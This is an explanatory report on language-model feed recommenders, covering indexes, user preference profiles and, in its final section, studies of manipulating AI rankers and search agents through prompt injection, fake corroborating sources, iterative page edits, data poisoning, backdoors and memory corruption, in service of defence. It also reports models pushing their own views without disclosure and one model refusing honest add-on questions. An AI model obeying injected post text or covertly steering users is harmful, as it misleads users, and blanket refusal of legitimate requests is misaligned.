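Websites in this system can search their own items, but a user who wants posts from sources she doesn't know needs an index that covers many sites. Sharing one index is much cheaper than building separate ones, so a single organisation could end up running it for everyone.

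Making the first selection on users' devices would reduce the computation a central service has to do. The system would still need an index, because a local model can select only from posts that somebody has already collected.

Lazar and colleagues have a stronger answer in open protocols. Where posts are public and easy to copy, several organisations can build competing indexes, and anyone can check whether one of them is leaving posts out. A small non-profit could afford to store the embeddings and label the posts. An embedding of 256 numbers takes about one kilobyte, so a million posts a day would need about 370 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Labelling all those posts with Luna would cost about $11,000 a year.

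An index of all the major platforms would be harder to build. Labelling a hundred times as many posts would cost $1.1 million a year, excluding video, and the platforms may refuse to supply the posts. A search company or one of the platforms might be most able to build such an index.

Lazar and colleagues suggest keeping a single index separate from the ranking, which would at least let users change rankers without losing their sources. But the shortlist limit applies here too. If the index owner omitted three quarters of the posts a user would value most, the owner would have more influence over her feed than any ranker she chose, and she would have no obvious way to notice.

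The same concern applies to the embeddings that Li and colleagues propose, because they need a central maintainer, who would decide which texts count as similar. If the embedding model were trained mainly on national news, it might treat two very different local disputes as the same subject, and every website that used it would make the same error. Publishing the model would let outsiders test it and build alternatives, but a website would have to recalculate the embedding of every item before switching to one.

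## Working out what a user wants

Even with a good index, a recommender has to infer what the user wants from partly impulsive behaviour and a few statements that may be vague or aspirational.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares stated interests with clicks for 698 users of a news recommender. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests, but stated interests were much worse at capturing the full range of what people read. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. They excluded four people who showed no such gap, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

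### When more engagement leaves the user worse off

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen, while the reflective self cares whether the whole visit is a good use of time. They compare the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will not refill it.

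The model uses four numbers:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as she still wants to read.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next post whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

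A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, the user sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W. This gives

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self does not open the app. In this invented case, W = 1, v = 1.3 and q = 0.9, and the platform changes only how moreish its posts are.

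| Moreishness p | Posts per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0, because she quits | 0 |

A platform that judged its A/B tests by visit length would raise p to 0.75, the point at which the user gains nothing from the app. If it raised p any further, a highly engaged user would suddenly leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising visit length leaves the user with no gain whenever only p varies.

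Longer visits can also be good for her. If better posts raised q to about 0.917 while p stayed at 0, she would again see 12 posts per visit, but her benefit would be 3.6 instead of 1. The platform cannot distinguish the two cases by the length of her visits.

Some moreishness can benefit the user. If moreish posts are also more enjoyable, so that v = 1.3 + 0.4p, her benefit rises to a peak of 4 at p = 0.5, so removing all moreish posts would make her worse off. Engagement peaks at p = 0.87, with about 16 posts per visit, when her benefit has fallen back to 0.

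The platform in this model wants only to help its users, so replacing a greedy company with a well-meaning one would not solve the problem. The model assumes that a user's reflective preferences are her real ones and that her reflective self decides whether to open the app, so it does not describe someone who opens the app out of habit. But if the model is roughly right, deliberate actions such as searching for a topic are better evidence of considered preferences than watching a fifth video in a row.

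In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender with two parts, one rewarded for engagement and the other for discouraging long sessions. When both parts learned from every interaction, compulsive use fell substantially with no loss of engagement. When they learned separately, many simulated users eventually left. These users were simple programs, so the result is a reason to test the design on people but isn't evidence that it would help them.

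### Building a preference profile

#### Asking questions

An empty text box is a poor way to find out what users want, because they have to think of every detail and exception themselves. For example, someone who asks for tennis articles might want match reports or advice on their serve.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they like to read. GPT-4 invented articles and asked whether the person would read them, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. After an interview of up to five minutes, it predicted which real articles the person would want to read. The researchers also tried the method on rules for valid email addresses and on when it is ethical to steal bread. The three topics had 388 participants in all.

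For articles, open-ended questions worked significantly better than having people label examples. Yes-or-no questions produced better predictions than people's own written descriptions in all three tasks, although the difference for moral questions could have been due to chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description. Concrete examples also exposed mistakes in what people said they wanted. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

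#### Writing a profile from the user's history

A system can also draft the profile itself. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify does this for millions of listeners. Spotify summarises what each person plays, follows and hides over several periods, and a language model turns the summary into four short descriptions, covering music, podcasts, audiobooks and listening habits. Spotify instructs the model to prioritise recent evidence, keep lasting tastes and avoid sensitive guesses.

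Spotify lets listeners add a note such as "more jazz" and stores it separately from their behaviour, so the model can distinguish the two. Without that separation, a system might combine "reads politics every day" and "wants less politics" into "moderately interested in politics", which misdescribes both what the user reads and what they want.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes profiles that also separate likes from dislikes. A language model summarises items rated 4 or 5 as the user's likes and items rated 1 or 2 as dislikes. Writing the summary takes 10 to 13 seconds, but the system does this only when it creates or edits a profile. Using the profile to make recommendations takes about 20 milliseconds.

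#### Editing and updating it

Spotify's listeners cannot rewrite their profiles directly, but they can submit notes. The system checks each note for relevance and safety, then uses it the next time it generates the profile. *PILOT* (2025), an experimental feed editor, gives users more control by letting them pause, edit or remove each entry, or restore an earlier version of the whole profile.

Small additions to a user's profile may work better than complete rewrites. Fazelnia and colleagues tested requests for particular genres and moods, and found that recommendations moved closer to the request when they added it to the existing profile than when a language model rewrote the profile.

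### How accurate written profiles are

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues made an early comparison of natural language profiles with conventional methods in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024). They had a language model summarise each user's reviews in at most 200 tokens, then trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to predict star ratings from the summary and an item's title. The table gives the root mean square error in stars, which measures typical error with extra weight on large mistakes. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, learns a list of numbers for each user and item.

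| Method | Amazon films and television | TripAdvisor hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 1.505 | 1.277 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.925 | 0.786 |
| Written profile | 0.941 | 0.804 |

Replacing the numbers with a readable paragraph increased the error by only about 2%. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have likewise found written profiles about as accurate as existing systems, and these profiles may be especially useful for people with little history.

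A model can predict ratings accurately without knowing a user's tastes. If she gives most films four or five stars, it can predict her ratings fairly well from her generosity and each film's reputation. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) confirmed the original system's accuracy but found that it had learned little beyond these two things. When they changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers, predicted ratings rose by about the same amount for romance, action and crime films. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%.

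Another test measured how well the system could pick out one film a user had liked from among 99 others she had never interacted with. On average, it ranked the liked film above 51–54% of the others, compared with 50% for guessing, 70% for ranking by popularity and 81% for a conventional system trained for ranking.

The evidence on edits conflicts. Ramos and colleagues had earlier reported that adding a new interest to a profile brought more matching items into the top ten. The later tests are harder to pass, and they offer a plausible reason for the failure. The training data contained only items that people had chosen to review, so the model had no examples of a mismatch between a user and an item. This is a flaw in the training rather than in written profiles themselves. Amazon's personal agents, which learned from items that users had ignored, outperformed conventional systems.

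Using a widely used system at Spotify, Fazelnia and colleagues measured how well descriptions of a listener predicted future tracks. The score is 1 when the right track comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on, averaged over all cases. Written profiles scored 0.937, behavioural embeddings 0.956, and the two together 0.962. The combination improved predictions for only about 30% of listeners. In search, the profile improved the ranking by 0.9%, the embedding by 1.7%, and the two together by 2.2%.

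Written profiles therefore seem slightly less accurate than the best behavioural data, but somewhat useful alongside it. However, Spotify wrote its profiles mainly from listening records, so these tests do not show how much an independent statement of what someone wants would add.

### Keeping up with a user over months

A profile of a user's preferences can become inaccurate within months. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, asking them to rate preferences that a planned event might affect. About 17.5% of events changed two to five of the six related preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

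The researchers used these results to generate six-month conversations between simulated users and an assistant. A user might say she had become a chief executive, for example, but not that she now wanted direct advice instead of philosophical discussion. Models then chose which of five replies suited her current preferences.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on unchanged ones, and their wrong answers included the outdated preference more often than expected by chance. On 200 questions about changed preferences, the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%.

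Better memory would probably not be enough. Neither newer model did better when the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations. But when the user stated the change in one added sentence, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A recommender that learns of a new job or a house move should therefore ask what the user wants now.

HorizonBench is deliberately difficult because it includes only questions that five models answered wrongly without the history. It also tests replies from an assistant instead of posts in a feed. When people saw the user's earlier preference and her account of the event, a majority agreed with the intended answer on 87% of sampled questions, so some of the models' mistakes may be defensible.

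### Requests that are hard to follow

#### Less politics, from someone who reads all of it

A user may ask for less politics but read every political post in her feed. A system that follows her behaviour will keep showing her these posts, while one that follows her request literally may hide a post about a council plan to close her street. She might regret reading the posts, dislike only the insults in them, or want less national politics only. One person interviewed by Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried to avoid politics but still sometimes liked to read political articles.

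Suppose a user asks to see less politics but reads every political post. In the two-selves model, her reading is weak evidence that she wants these posts, because it may come from her impulsive self. Searching for a candidate's policies would be stronger evidence. The system could follow her request, ask whether she means all politics or only the arguments, and check two weeks later whether she has missed anything she wanted.

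#### Requests that conflict

A user's requests may conflict, as when she asks for more news from home and less about war while her home country is at war. Averaging the two requests could produce a feed that satisfies neither. The system can instead show her both requests and ask which should take priority. If she does not answer, it could follow the newer or more specific one and mark the other as paused.

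Long profiles cause trouble even when their entries don't contradict each other. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, cites earlier research showing that language models perform worse the more constraints they must satisfy at once. Forty accurate entries could therefore produce a worse feed than the ten most important of them.

#### Firm bans and mild tastes

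When a recommender ranks posts by a weighted sum, high predicted engagement can outweigh a user's dislike. That is fine for someone who would like slightly fewer celebrity clips, but not for someone with an eating disorder who has banned diet posts. A ban needs a filter that removes posts regardless of their score.

*SafeCRS* (2026), a film recommendation system, uses both specific content warnings and weighted general ratings to represent what a user wants to avoid. For an aversion to gore, it combines a list of warnings, such as amputation, with weights of 1 on violence and 0.3 on frightening scenes. For someone who cannot bear to see animals harmed, it uses only specific warnings, because a general violence rating reveals little about harm to animals.

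Similarity search handles requests to exclude something badly. In Spotify's tests, requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of matching tracks in the top 20 from 56% to 74%. But "no electronic music" moved recommendations towards electronic music, the same problem as with "no AI hype".

A filter also needs facts about each item. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) tested whether seven models respected explicit requirements for a car's transmission or drivetrain. Mistral-14B violated these requirements in at least 17 of 447 answers. GPT-5 had no confirmed violations, but the researchers could verify only 80 of its 447 answers. Similarly, a filter that reads only captions cannot catch a diet video captioned "my morning".

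Systems should be careful about inferring dislikes. *CoNRec* (2026) points out that people who give an item no positive feedback are usually neutral about it. Even real dislikes can mislead a model that has no information about how strong they are. In *What Makes LLMs Effective Sequential Recommenders?* (2025), including disliked items improved predictions when the ratings were included too, and made predictions worse when they were not.

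#### Wishes that expire

A request for wedding ideas should expire after the wedding, or sooner if the couple separates. The simplest solution is to date each stored preference and ask the user about it again when it may be out of date. The system could also halve an interest's weight each month unless the user renews it. Bans should not fade this way, because wrongly dropping one can do more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

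#### Preferences the recommender has changed

A recommender can distort its own profile of a user even if the user's tastes never change. Suppose a user likes technology and gardening equally, and clicks on half the posts she sees about each. By chance, her first feed is 60% technology, so 60% of her clicks are on technology. If the system gives each topic a share of the feed proportional to the square of its click count, technology rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The profile now describes someone who barely cares about gardening. Dividing each topic's clicks by the number of posts shown on that topic would have revealed the same 50% interest in both.

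The feed may also change what the user wants. In the trial on X, for example, the ranked feed led people to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Clicks alone don't show whether a user was glad to discover an interest or would rather not have acquired it. A system rewarded for accurate predictions could also increase its reward by making people easier to predict.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked for such an effect by comparing the later choices of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written their own descriptions, and found no shift. But a five-minute interview is a poor guide to the effect of a feed that someone reads for years. A better test would randomly assign people to different feeds for months, ask them before and after what they want, and ask whether they welcome any change.

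### When the model has opinions of its own

When a language model writes a profile or ranks posts, its own leanings can also affect the result. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' leanings affect their advice on 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software and trust in AI. They first made six models pick a side on each question. Then, in new conversations, they asked the same models to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise a user who faced the decision personally.

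Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4. Suppose a model chooses to support cancelling student debt, and positive scores favour cancellation. If its reply scores +3 when the user supports cancellation and +1 when the user opposes it, the average, 2, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, 1, measures the influence of the user's position.

When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so almost perfectly, whichever side it was. They behaved very differently when users wanted help thinking a question through. The last column covers replies that criticised only the user's side, across all five subjects.

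| Model | Response to users on public policy | One-sided criticism that disclosed the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Mostly followed the user | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Mostly followed the user | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | Mostly followed the user | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Moved towards its own position | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Usually gave no verdict | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Usually gave no verdict | 0% |

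Models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they disagreed with it and in 16% when they agreed. Overall, 85% of the critical replies did not disclose that the model had a view. The models pushed their own positions more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of the three models with public weights. On public policy, they could identify with 88% accuracy the side Ministral had picked, compared with 53% for simple guessing, even though its replies followed the user almost perfectly. Changing this internal signal reversed the advice of two of the three models. Companies might therefore be able to reduce the influence of a model's opinions, though at full strength the change garbled about half of Ministral's replies.

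A model that selects reading material could have a similar influence and be harder to detect. It could fulfil a user's request for articles about student debt while ranking those that favour cancellation slightly higher. The articles would be real, and nothing in the user's profile would reveal this bias. If millions of people used the same model, all their feeds could be biased in the same direction.

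However, Pradhan and colleagues did not test ranking, so this is a plausible risk, not a finding. Ranking posts against a written request may be more like arguing an assigned side, where the models set their own positions aside. The study also did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind, and it used one English template for each kind of request. A direct test would give a model pairs of equally good articles on opposite sides of an issue, ask it to rank them for various users, and check whether it favours the side it picks when forced to choose.

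### Effort, narrow feeds and privacy

#### Will users do the work?

Most people ignore feed settings, so a profile that depends on them will often stay empty. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a browser extension that asks people small questions while they watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference for avoiding such clips. It acts on these preferences by adding and removing videos, and by simulating viewing behaviour so that YouTube's algorithm adapts.

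In a 10-day trial with 15 people, those who received these prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the prompted group's feeds and 20% of the other group's. The two groups found their systems about equally easy to use.

The trial was too small and short to show that most people would keep answering for a year, but it suggests that low use of settings pages is partly a design problem. A profile inferred from history also provides a starting point for people who answer nothing, though it is based on revealed preferences.

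#### Will profiles narrow what people see?

Barua and colleagues found that the two groups' feeds were similarly diverse, so following preferences more closely did not narrow them, at least over ten days. The young adults in Kim and colleagues' study prioritised accuracy and diversity when they designed a news feed for a fictional person, but people may choose more responsibly for somebody else than for themselves. The stated-preference feeds that Milli and colleagues built, however, were more one-sided.

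Incomplete profiles can also make a feed too narrow. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, 23% of users had not listed the category they clicked on most, so a feed limited to stated interests would have removed that category. Reserving perhaps one post in ten for subjects outside the profile would limit the damage and help the system notice new interests.

#### Is an accurate profile a privacy risk?

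Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Keeping a user's profile secret is not enough, because the recommendations themselves reveal information. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) describes a method that infers users' attributes from only the films, music, books or news a system recommends to them. Recommendations that fit a user more closely are likely to reveal more about them.

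Designers can reduce the risk. Spotify monitors its profiles for identifying details and for guesses about legally protected characteristics. A system can also store an instruction without the reason for it, such as "no diet posts" instead of "recovering from an eating disorder". But the instruction still hints at the reason, and removing every sensitive detail may make a profile less useful to the people who most need one.

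### How to check a profile

Developers can test whether the profile predicts what the user does next by holding out her recent choices. The system builds the profile without her last two weeks of activity, then ranks the items she chose in that period among others she could have chosen. Its ranking should be more accurate than a popularity ranking and more accurate than the same system's ranking with a stranger's profile. In Spotify's version of this test, a language model ranking five tracks scored 0.776 with the listener's own profile, 0.656 with no profile and 0.477 with someone else's.

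A profile may predict a user's impulses rather than what she wants, so the system also needs to ask about regret. It could pick posts at random, so that memorable ones do not dominate, and ask her a day after she sees each one whether she is glad she saw it. One question a day gives 30 answers a month, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for a single user. That is enough to detect a feed she mostly regrets, but comparing two versions of the profile would require answers from many users.

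Correction rates, the share of profile entries that users change or delete, can reveal mistakes that neither test catches. A low rate may only mean that users didn't look, so the system should show them a few random entries and count corrections among those they reviewed. Users may also approve a profile that works poorly. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a music study in which how well people thought a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well it worked. The system should also change one entry at a time and check that the feed changes as intended, which would have exposed the fault that Mamie and van den Bergh found.

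## Resisting prompt injection and posts written to game the ranking

A recommender can have an accurate profile of a user and still show her the wrong posts if the people who wrote them can influence the ranking model. A language model receives its instructions and the posts it has to judge as one stretch of text, with no reliable separation between them. Authors can therefore write posts to influence the model as well as to inform readers, and most gain from ranking higher. They have the same incentive with conventional recommenders, but those rely mainly on records of behaviour, so manipulators have to fake clicks or accounts, whereas the text of a post may be enough to manipulate a language model.

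Manipulators have four main methods:

- Prompt injection places text in a post that the model treats as an instruction, such as an order to rank the post first.
- Persuasive wording gives no orders. It makes claims, or imitates signs of popularity or authority, that lead the model to rate the post more highly.
- Data poisoning corrupts what the system learns from or searches, for example with fake ratings or planted pages.
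- Memory corruption changes the notes an agent keeps about its user, so the effect outlasts the post that caused it.

A defence against one method of manipulating the ranking may not stop another. For example, a filter that detects hidden instructions will let through a false claim written in ordinary prose.

### Early attacks on search engines

Most of the evidence comes from search and shopping, where sellers have a reason to cheat. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied systems that answer questions by summarising web pages. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight products in each of 50 categories and asked several models for recommendations. For the product each model ranked lowest, they had another language model write and refine text to add to that product's page.

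| Model | Average gain, in places | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.4 | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.1 | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.0 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.0 | 96% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.9 | 54% |

The researchers tested the Perplexity model with text they had developed against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker can therefore develop text on one system and use it against another. But the researchers gave the Perplexity model their pages' addresses, so this test skipped the step where a search engine has to find the pages.

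Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, attacked live products. They invented a camera, put it on their own website, and asked Bing Copilot to choose between it and real cameras from established brands. Bing recommended the fake camera 34% of the time. After they added a prompt injection to the camera's page, Bing recommended it 59% of the time, about as often as the real cameras.

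Injected text on one page could also promote another page. In Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% when the text was on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Bing's answer did not mention the page that contained the attack, so a user could not have traced it.

These tests also made the attack easier, because the researchers told Bing to search their obscure site. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024, so the rates apply to an older version of the product.

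### What happens when everyone attacks

Nestaas and colleagues also tested attacks by several of four competing products at once. The sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain by attacking, no matter how many rivals already were, but when all four attacked, every product was recommended less often than when none did.

An invented case with two sellers shows the structure. Each cell gives the chance that the model recommends the first seller.

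| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First seller holds back | 50% | 10% |
| First seller attacks | 70% | 30% |

Attacking raises a seller's chance of being recommended by 20 percentage points whatever the rival does, so both sellers attack and each is recommended 30% of the time instead of 50%. In the other 40% of cases, the user gets no recommendation. In the experiment, Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, similarly often declined to recommend anything once several pages contained attacks.

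Sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason not to attack the search engine. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, a seller who attacks gains 20 points once, then loses 20 points in every later round if her rival retaliates permanently. She does at least as well by holding back if she values each round at least half as much as the one before it.

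That condition is hard to meet on a social network. A spammer with disposable accounts places almost no value on the next round. Rivals cannot retaliate against an attack they haven't noticed, and thousands of authors compete for the same places in the ranking. The platform therefore has to change the incentives itself. It can make attacks less likely to work, for instance by detecting them, or harder to carry out, for instance by limiting how often an account can post or edit.

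### Wording that exploits a model's biases

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested sales techniques on language models. They gave six models lists of ten products, changed the description of one product at a time, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

Claims that a product was popular made models recommend it more often. For cameras, the increase was 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Claims that a product was exclusive lowered the rate by 16 to 46 points, and claims that it was about to sell out usually lowered it too. Advertising a discount without changing the price generally helped a product more than halving the price without mentioning it. These averages include only products with a statistically significant change, so they exaggerate the effect on a typical product. For popularity claims about cameras, between three and eight of the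 ten products showed a significant change.

The researchers then told the models to act as unbiased recommenders and focus on product features, but popularity claims still raised the rate by 13 to 38 points. Having Claude 3.7 reason before answering did not help much either.

Deleting such claims is a poor solution because some are true and useful. A camera's popularity is weak evidence that it is good, and a real discount matters to a buyer. Nestaas and colleagues point to a similar difficulty. Models tend to favour text that closely matches the user's request, and writing that way is already ordinary search engine optimisation advice for website owners.

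The boundary is even less clear in a feed that rewards constructive posts. Authors who argue more respectfully and authors who wrap the same insults in a few polite phrases have both changed their writing to get a higher score from the model, so evidence that an author optimised a post does not by itself show that the post is dishonest.

### Injected text in models that compare posts

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking step alone. They asked models to choose the more relevant of two passages, pick the best of four, or put four in order. They then inserted an instruction into a passage the model had not chosen and asked again.

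The simplest attack reversed GPT-4.1-mini's choice between two passages in 99% of cases and Llama-3.3-70B's in every case. Larger models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family, perhaps because they follow instructions better. The exception was Flan-T5, an older design that processes its input with one network and writes its answer with another. Attacks on it succeeded only about 3% of the time, but it could not produce a valid ordering of four passages even without an attack.

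Attacks worked best on the collection with the shortest texts, which averaged about 50 words. Many social media posts are that short or shorter, so an injected sentence would make up a large part of the model's input.

The team also measured the damage to whole rankings by scoring them from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible top ten. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.73 without an attack and 0.14 on average with one. A simple keyword search scored 0.51, so using the attacked model was much worse than using no language model. But the researchers had injected text into every irrelevant passage on a shortlist of 100, which resembles a feed flooded with attacks more than one with a single hostile post among hundreds of honest ones.

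#### Whether the attack reaches the model

An attack changes the post that contains it, so the post may no longer reach the shortlist. The same team tested this in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) with products from Amazon. A search step found ten products, a language model reordered them, and the same model recommended three of its top five. The table shows how often the attacked product was among those three.

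| Kind of attack | Attacked page placed on the shortlist | Attacked page has to be found first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 44% | 15% |
| Strings calculated from the model's internal workings | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Text refined by a language model through trial and error | 50–57% | 40–54% |

The fixed instruction failed mostly because it made the page less relevant to the search. The success rate of one refined attack rose from about 50% to 54% when the search step had to find the page, because the attack's text repeated the user's query and the search step ranks such matches higher. Candidate generation therefore helps filter out clumsy attacks but can help well-written ones succeed.

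This test deliberately used a vulnerable language model, Qwen3-8B. It is about the size of the model that scores posts in Meta's Shape Your Feed, so its weaknesses matter for systems that have to keep running costs low.

### What newer search agents get wrong

Recent models resist explicit instructions much better. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers replaced some real search results with pages promoting a chosen product or service, then checked whether the model recommended it.

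| Manipulation | Average success, 13 models | Success against the most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false claims | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Search summary that does not match the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite each other | 37.2% | 75.0% |

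Hidden instructions now almost always fail, but fake evidence often works. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a web page, which have no legitimate purpose there, but not to ignore evidence, which the agent must read to do its job. The number of separate sources mattered most. In a follow-up test on Gemini 3 Flash, fake agreement succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three, while repeating one source made little difference.

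The success rates also understate the attacker's influence. When the chain of citations failed to get a recommendation, 15% of the answers still moved noticeably towards what the attacker wanted.

Across all the manipulations, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini, and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Smaller versions were usually more vulnerable, with rates of 6.4% for GPT-5.4-nano and 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues warn that choosing a cheaper model can mean accepting weaker protection. This is a particular worry for feeds, because a service that scores hundreds of posts per visit will choose a cheap model.

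#### Attackers who try again

Chen and colleagues prepared their fake pages in advance and did not adapt them to each model's answers, but real attackers can revise theirs. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, simulated this kind of revision with requests for restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. They saved the pages a model had found and let an attacking model edit one of them to promote a business. The attacking model had up to 20 attempts and was told after each one where the business ranked.

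The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. It never did so in 160 runs with the original pages. When the researchers tried their full set of 23 techniques, persistence made a large difference:

| Target model | First place after 1 attempt | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 39% | 48% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 4% | 17% | 26% |

Haiku's 13% on the first attempt is close to the 12.5% that Chen and colleagues measured for the same model, though the tasks were different and the match may be a coincidence. The rise to 61% with repeated attempts is a real effect, and it shows that a test with fixed attacks can make a model look several times safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

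Plain claims again beat instructions in visible text, scoring 0.96 for ranking improvement, out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.21 for instructions. When the researchers replayed successful edits in new sessions, the business still ranked first 81% of the time. The study covers only four requests and assumes that the edited page has already been found, so its rates don't estimate what happens on the open web.

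### Poisoned data and corrupted memory

Data poisoning is older than language models. Sellers have long used fake accounts and ratings to promote products, and a survey by Wang and colleagues describes newer versions in which language models run the fake accounts, making them behave more like people. The survey also describes backdoor attacks, which plant examples in the training data so that the trained model promotes any item containing a particular trigger. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

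Attackers can also combine methods. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites an item's title to resemble titles the system tends to recommend, and adds plausible fake histories in which users choose that item. A platform that checks text against behaviour would then find that they match. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) notes that attacks through text require few resources and no knowledge of a system's internals, and often transfer between models. It also says that existing defences against poisoned data have limited effectiveness.

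An attack that alters an agent's memory can keep working long after the agent reads the malicious post. Suppose an agent reads a post about running shoes and writes a note for future use. If the post can influence that note, the agent may record in the user's profile that they prefer a certain brand. The author could delete the post the next day and the agent would still favour the brand for months. Wang and colleagues cite an attack called DrunkAgent that interferes with memory updates in this way. There is little evidence on how often such attacks succeed against agents that people use.

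### How much damage one success can do

The risk depends on how often attacks succeed and on what the system's design allows it to do once an attack has worked.

| Design | What one hostile post can affect |
|---|---|
| Scores one post at a time, has no tools and returns only a number | The position of that post |
| Reads many posts together and puts them in order | The position of every post in the batch |
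| Searches the web and decides what to look for next | The sources the user sees, and what the agent reads afterwards |
| Can update a lasting profile | Future feeds, until someone corrects the profile |
| Has the user's accounts and private information | Messages, purchases, installed software and leaked secrets |

The safest design has the language model score each post separately, so a hostile post cannot affect the scores of others. The value model also limits how much the attack can raise the post's own total. If the language model's score runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.5, a hijacked score adds at most 0.5 to the total.

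The argument for scoring posts one at a time is that its failures are small, which does not mean that attacks on it fail more often. Yin and colleagues left this design out of their ranking tests because the attacks they studied work by disrupting comparisons.

Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in ten situations such as handling payroll or trading. Three fake sources recommended an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the add-on every time and supplied the command to install it. In a real attack, a user or agent who followed that advice would have run the attacker's software.

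Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten times under attack, but this kind of caution protects users from false recommendations by withholding true ones as well. The model gave no useful answer to any of the ten honest versions, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as a legitimate option.

### Defences and what they cost

#### Isolation

A recommender can limit the damage from prompt injection by letting only a model with no tools or private data read strangers' posts. For each post, that model returns a number or a label from a fixed list, and a separate program uses those outputs to build the feed. An injected instruction can then cause only a wrong number or label.

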